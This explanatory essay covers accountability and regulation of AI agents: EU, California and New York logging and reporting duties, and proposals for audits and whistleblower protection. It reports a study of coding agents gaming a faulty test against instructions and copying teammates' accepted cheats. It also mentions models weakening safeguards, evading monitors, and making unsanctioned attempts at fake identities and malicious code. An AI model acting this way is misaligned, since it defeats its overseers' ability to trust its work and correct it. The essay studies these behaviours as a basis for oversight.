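Responsibility is harder to assign when agents work in teams, because one agent's output can change what another does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always fails. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

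Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw an empty record but not the sentence. The person who wrote the instructions therefore had a large influence on the cheating, despite having forbidden it.

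When the shared record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In another experiment, adding a later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of a warning also seems to matter. After an honest agent warned the team, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work.

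In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code may have shown them how to pass the test.

Cheating also continued after the original problem. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An investigator would therefore need to know where each conversation began and ended, and what information passed between conversations.

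Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. Most of the agents also ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

If a team of agents had written the grading script, a log of the last agent's actions might show only that it added a special case for blank answers. A log of every agent's actions might show that the last agent had just opened another agent's code with the same special case, that an automatic check had accepted that code ten minutes earlier, and that a third agent's warning had arrived too late. The investigator would then question whoever designed the check and the shared record, as well as the employee who merged the script.

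This requires the log to record which teammates' work each agent opened, what verdict it saw, and when warnings and reversals arrived. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. A company that tries this should keep a copy that investigators can read but the agents cannot.

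## What regulators and outside reviewers can see

Outsiders can use a company's records only if the company shares them or the law gives someone the right to ask for them. The prompts, the agent's commands and the approval behind the faulty grading script would all be internal records. A regulator might be able to demand a few of them. The public would see only the scores in the system card, which the script produced.

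### What the law requires

The main laws in Europe and the United States cover either particular uses of AI or the companies that build the most powerful models.

| Rules | Who must comply | What they must keep or report | From | Ordinary staff use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them | Automatic logs, for at least six months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | Not covered unless the task is itself high-risk |
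| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that put such models on the EU market | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework and release reports; confidential summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Not covered |
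| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | 1 January 2027 | Not covered |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works in use. The Act lists the minimum fields a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control, and an authority can demand the supplier's logs if it gives reasons.

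These duties would have begun in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an EU amendment postponed them a few days beforehand. The delay covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment expanded the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office.

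Using a chatbot to tidy up a report creates no duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act, but other uses can, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose and staff can change that purpose. If a recruiter uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 may make the employer the legal provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to keep logs for that system, even if the recruiter used a private account and the employer didn't know about it.

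Developers of general-purpose models must give the AI Office their technical documentation on request. They have further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a report on its risks. They must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California, by contrast, requires developers to publish such information.

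### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments replaced much of the original text with provisions like California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

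Both laws concern catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

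Large developers have to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That risk could arise in practices such as Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. Developers in California can set a different schedule if it is reasonable, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to agree to the change.

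These summaries give the states information about internal use that the public doesn't have, because both laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. But the company carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself, and neither law specifies which logs or measurements it must use. If staff began using a model just after one summary, the model could do nearly three months of work before the state learned of it.

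Incidents have shorter deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a warning within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards in 2026, the company's duty to report it in California would have depended on whether the agents had used deception and how much the risk had risen. The bug in the grading script would not count as an incident.

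The scores from that script might still cause legal trouble. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the script had graded a test of weapons knowledge, the company could probably rely on that exception for its first system card. Its defence would be much weaker if it repeated the scores after finding the bug.

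California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's ceiling is 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million and more for companies with higher revenue.

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The RAISE Act has the same rule. An investigator could recover a redacted paragraph about the grading script long after a log kept for six months had been deleted. But the rule covers only what the company wrote in the document, so it would not preserve the prompts.

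### A possible federal override

Congress could replace much of this. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

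The effect on records would depend on what the federal law replaced the state duties with. If it ended the quarterly summaries without requiring something similar, regulators could know less about internal use even if the law were stricter about releases. The two states have a more limited arrangement for incidents, under which they can accept reports filed under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though New York would still require a copy.

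The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That pace of change is a good reason to keep specific log formats out of statutes, but a weaker reason to let companies decide entirely what a risk assessment contains, since a regulator can update its reporting forms much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

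### Models that have no system card

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise require a transparency report when a company "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A laboratory's whole staff could therefore use a model for months without the company publishing a report on it.

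The EU has a similar gap. The Act's preamble says that a developer's own model need not count as on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this covers a model that writes training data for a commercial successor. A laboratory could call that work internal, but a regulator could reply that the product would not exist without it.

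Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release but staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If data from Model 2 went into a later Claude model, that model's public summary might not mention Model 2. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic's risk report also covers unreleased models.

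Regulators and outside reviewers could soon see less of what AI companies use internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be safely released, and that some people inside and outside the companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates about these models. If the companies did keep them internal, system cards would describe only their weaker models.

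The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't establish how many employees hold each view. But in their replies, the companies don't dispute that internal use carries risks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face.

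A laboratory could report on a model when its own staff start to use it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, and that the company monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning. OpenAI therefore had test results before most of its staff could use the model. A law could require a confidential system card at that point, and the company would already have much of the material.

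### Three proposals for more disclosure

OpenAI said in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, proposes that companies publish redacted reports on this progress and share measurements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since changed its name. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements, powerful internal deployments and the company's monitoring. A separate auditor would check each year whether the company had followed the safety rules.

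Parts of the blueprint focus on model releases. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could not block a release, and a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Companies would report critical incidents involving "deployed models". By September, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wanted companies to disclose more. Lehane proposed that a company notify any organisation whose security its models had breached during development or evaluation, if the models had materially accessed or altered that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI was also working on a way to report serious misbehaviour by models used internally.

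The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the duties listed in OpenAI's policy blueprint form a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. For example, assessors cannot check a measurement until someone has agreed how to make it. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous. In Bovens's terms, the public and CAISI could ask questions, but the consequences of a bad answer would be uncertain.

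Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. They consider this promising for four measures: AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Companies would be reluctant to publish most of these. A rival could learn a lot about a laboratory's plans from how it divides its computing power, and a detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor might help someone repeat it.

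Industry totals protect individual companies but can hide the one that most needs attention. Suppose five companies report 2, 2, 2, 2 and 32 attempts to subvert oversight. The public would see a total of 40, or an average of 8, but could not tell that one company accounted for 80% of the attempts. Totals also give less protection when few companies contribute. If only two do, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. The regulator needs each company's figures, even if nobody else sees them.

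Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed closer supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also addresses internal use directly, by having a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

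An evaluator inside the company could learn things that no report contains. They could ask to see the grading script, talk to the employee who merged it and find out which other tests the same model had changed. The United States already places resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they supervise may come to see problems as the staff do. They also need someone outside to report to, because an evaluator who could raise concerns only with the laboratory's managers would work much like another internal reviewer.

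### Secrecy, cost and self-reported figures

Companies have good reasons for keeping some records secret. A list of what agents may do without approval could help an attacker choose which agent to hijack, and complete logs contain personal data and research ideas. Every outside office that holds copies could also leak them. SB 53 therefore requires the state to restrict the reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to read them.

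Supervision also requires money and scarce expertise. New York will charge large developers part of the cost of running its new office. OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to give CAISI funding, secure computers and flexible hiring rules before giving it major new duties. Without these resources, CAISI's staff could lack the time to read the detailed reports they receive.

Self-reported figures avoid most of these problems, but a company chooses what to count and can change its method. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", explaining on its Transparency Hub that incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The explanation helps, but readers can't tell from the label how much evidence would raise the estimate to "moderate".

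Outside reviewers can test a company's figures without copying all its records. Suppose a company reports that 2% of AI-written changes to its tests went through without human approval. An assessor draws 200 such changes at random and reads them on the company's premises, so the code never leaves the building. If the report is right, about four will lack approval. If the assessor finds 12, the estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%, and the company has to explain the difference.

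The assessor must draw the sample from a complete list of changes. Because the company supplies that list, the assessor should compare it with an independent record, such as the merges on the server that hosts the code. The assessor would also have to re-review some approved changes to judge how well the reviewers had checked them.

### Reviews by invitation

METR's review at Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest to this kind of inspection, because METR could compare the company's public account with internal data and question its staff. But METR was there by invitation and had no legal power to demand documents that Anthropic withheld or to fine the company. Its conclusions are still better evidence than Anthropic's own account alone.

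Outside testers can collect their own evidence about a model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). The institute didn't need logs from either company to find this out. Such tests show what a model can do, but they can't establish what it has done to a laboratory's own code.

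California's legislature passed two bills on outside reviewers in 2026. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence requirements. Both were awaiting the governor's decision when Lehane announced OpenAI's support. Independence matters because a reviewer who depends on a laboratory for access or fees has a reason to avoid offending it.

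### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a record the company never showed a reviewer, or a decision nobody recorded. SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

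The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an ordinary engineer who notices that a test is wrong. The state's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but protection is less certain for an engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule.

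Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An audit trail could help either side. For example, complaints about the employee's work recorded before the report would support the company, provided that nobody could have added them later.

Large developers in California must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report each month on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except those accused in the report. The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York have to rely mainly on the state's general protections. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI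 Act since August 2026.

A whistleblower can rarely prove how common a problem is, since most people see only their own team's work, but they can tell the authorities what to look for. If an employee reported that managers knew about the faulty script before they published the scores, the attorney general could sue and use the court's powers to obtain the messages and logs, provided the company still had them. But if only three people had known about the bug, the employee might hesitate to report it, because even an anonymous report would give them little protection.
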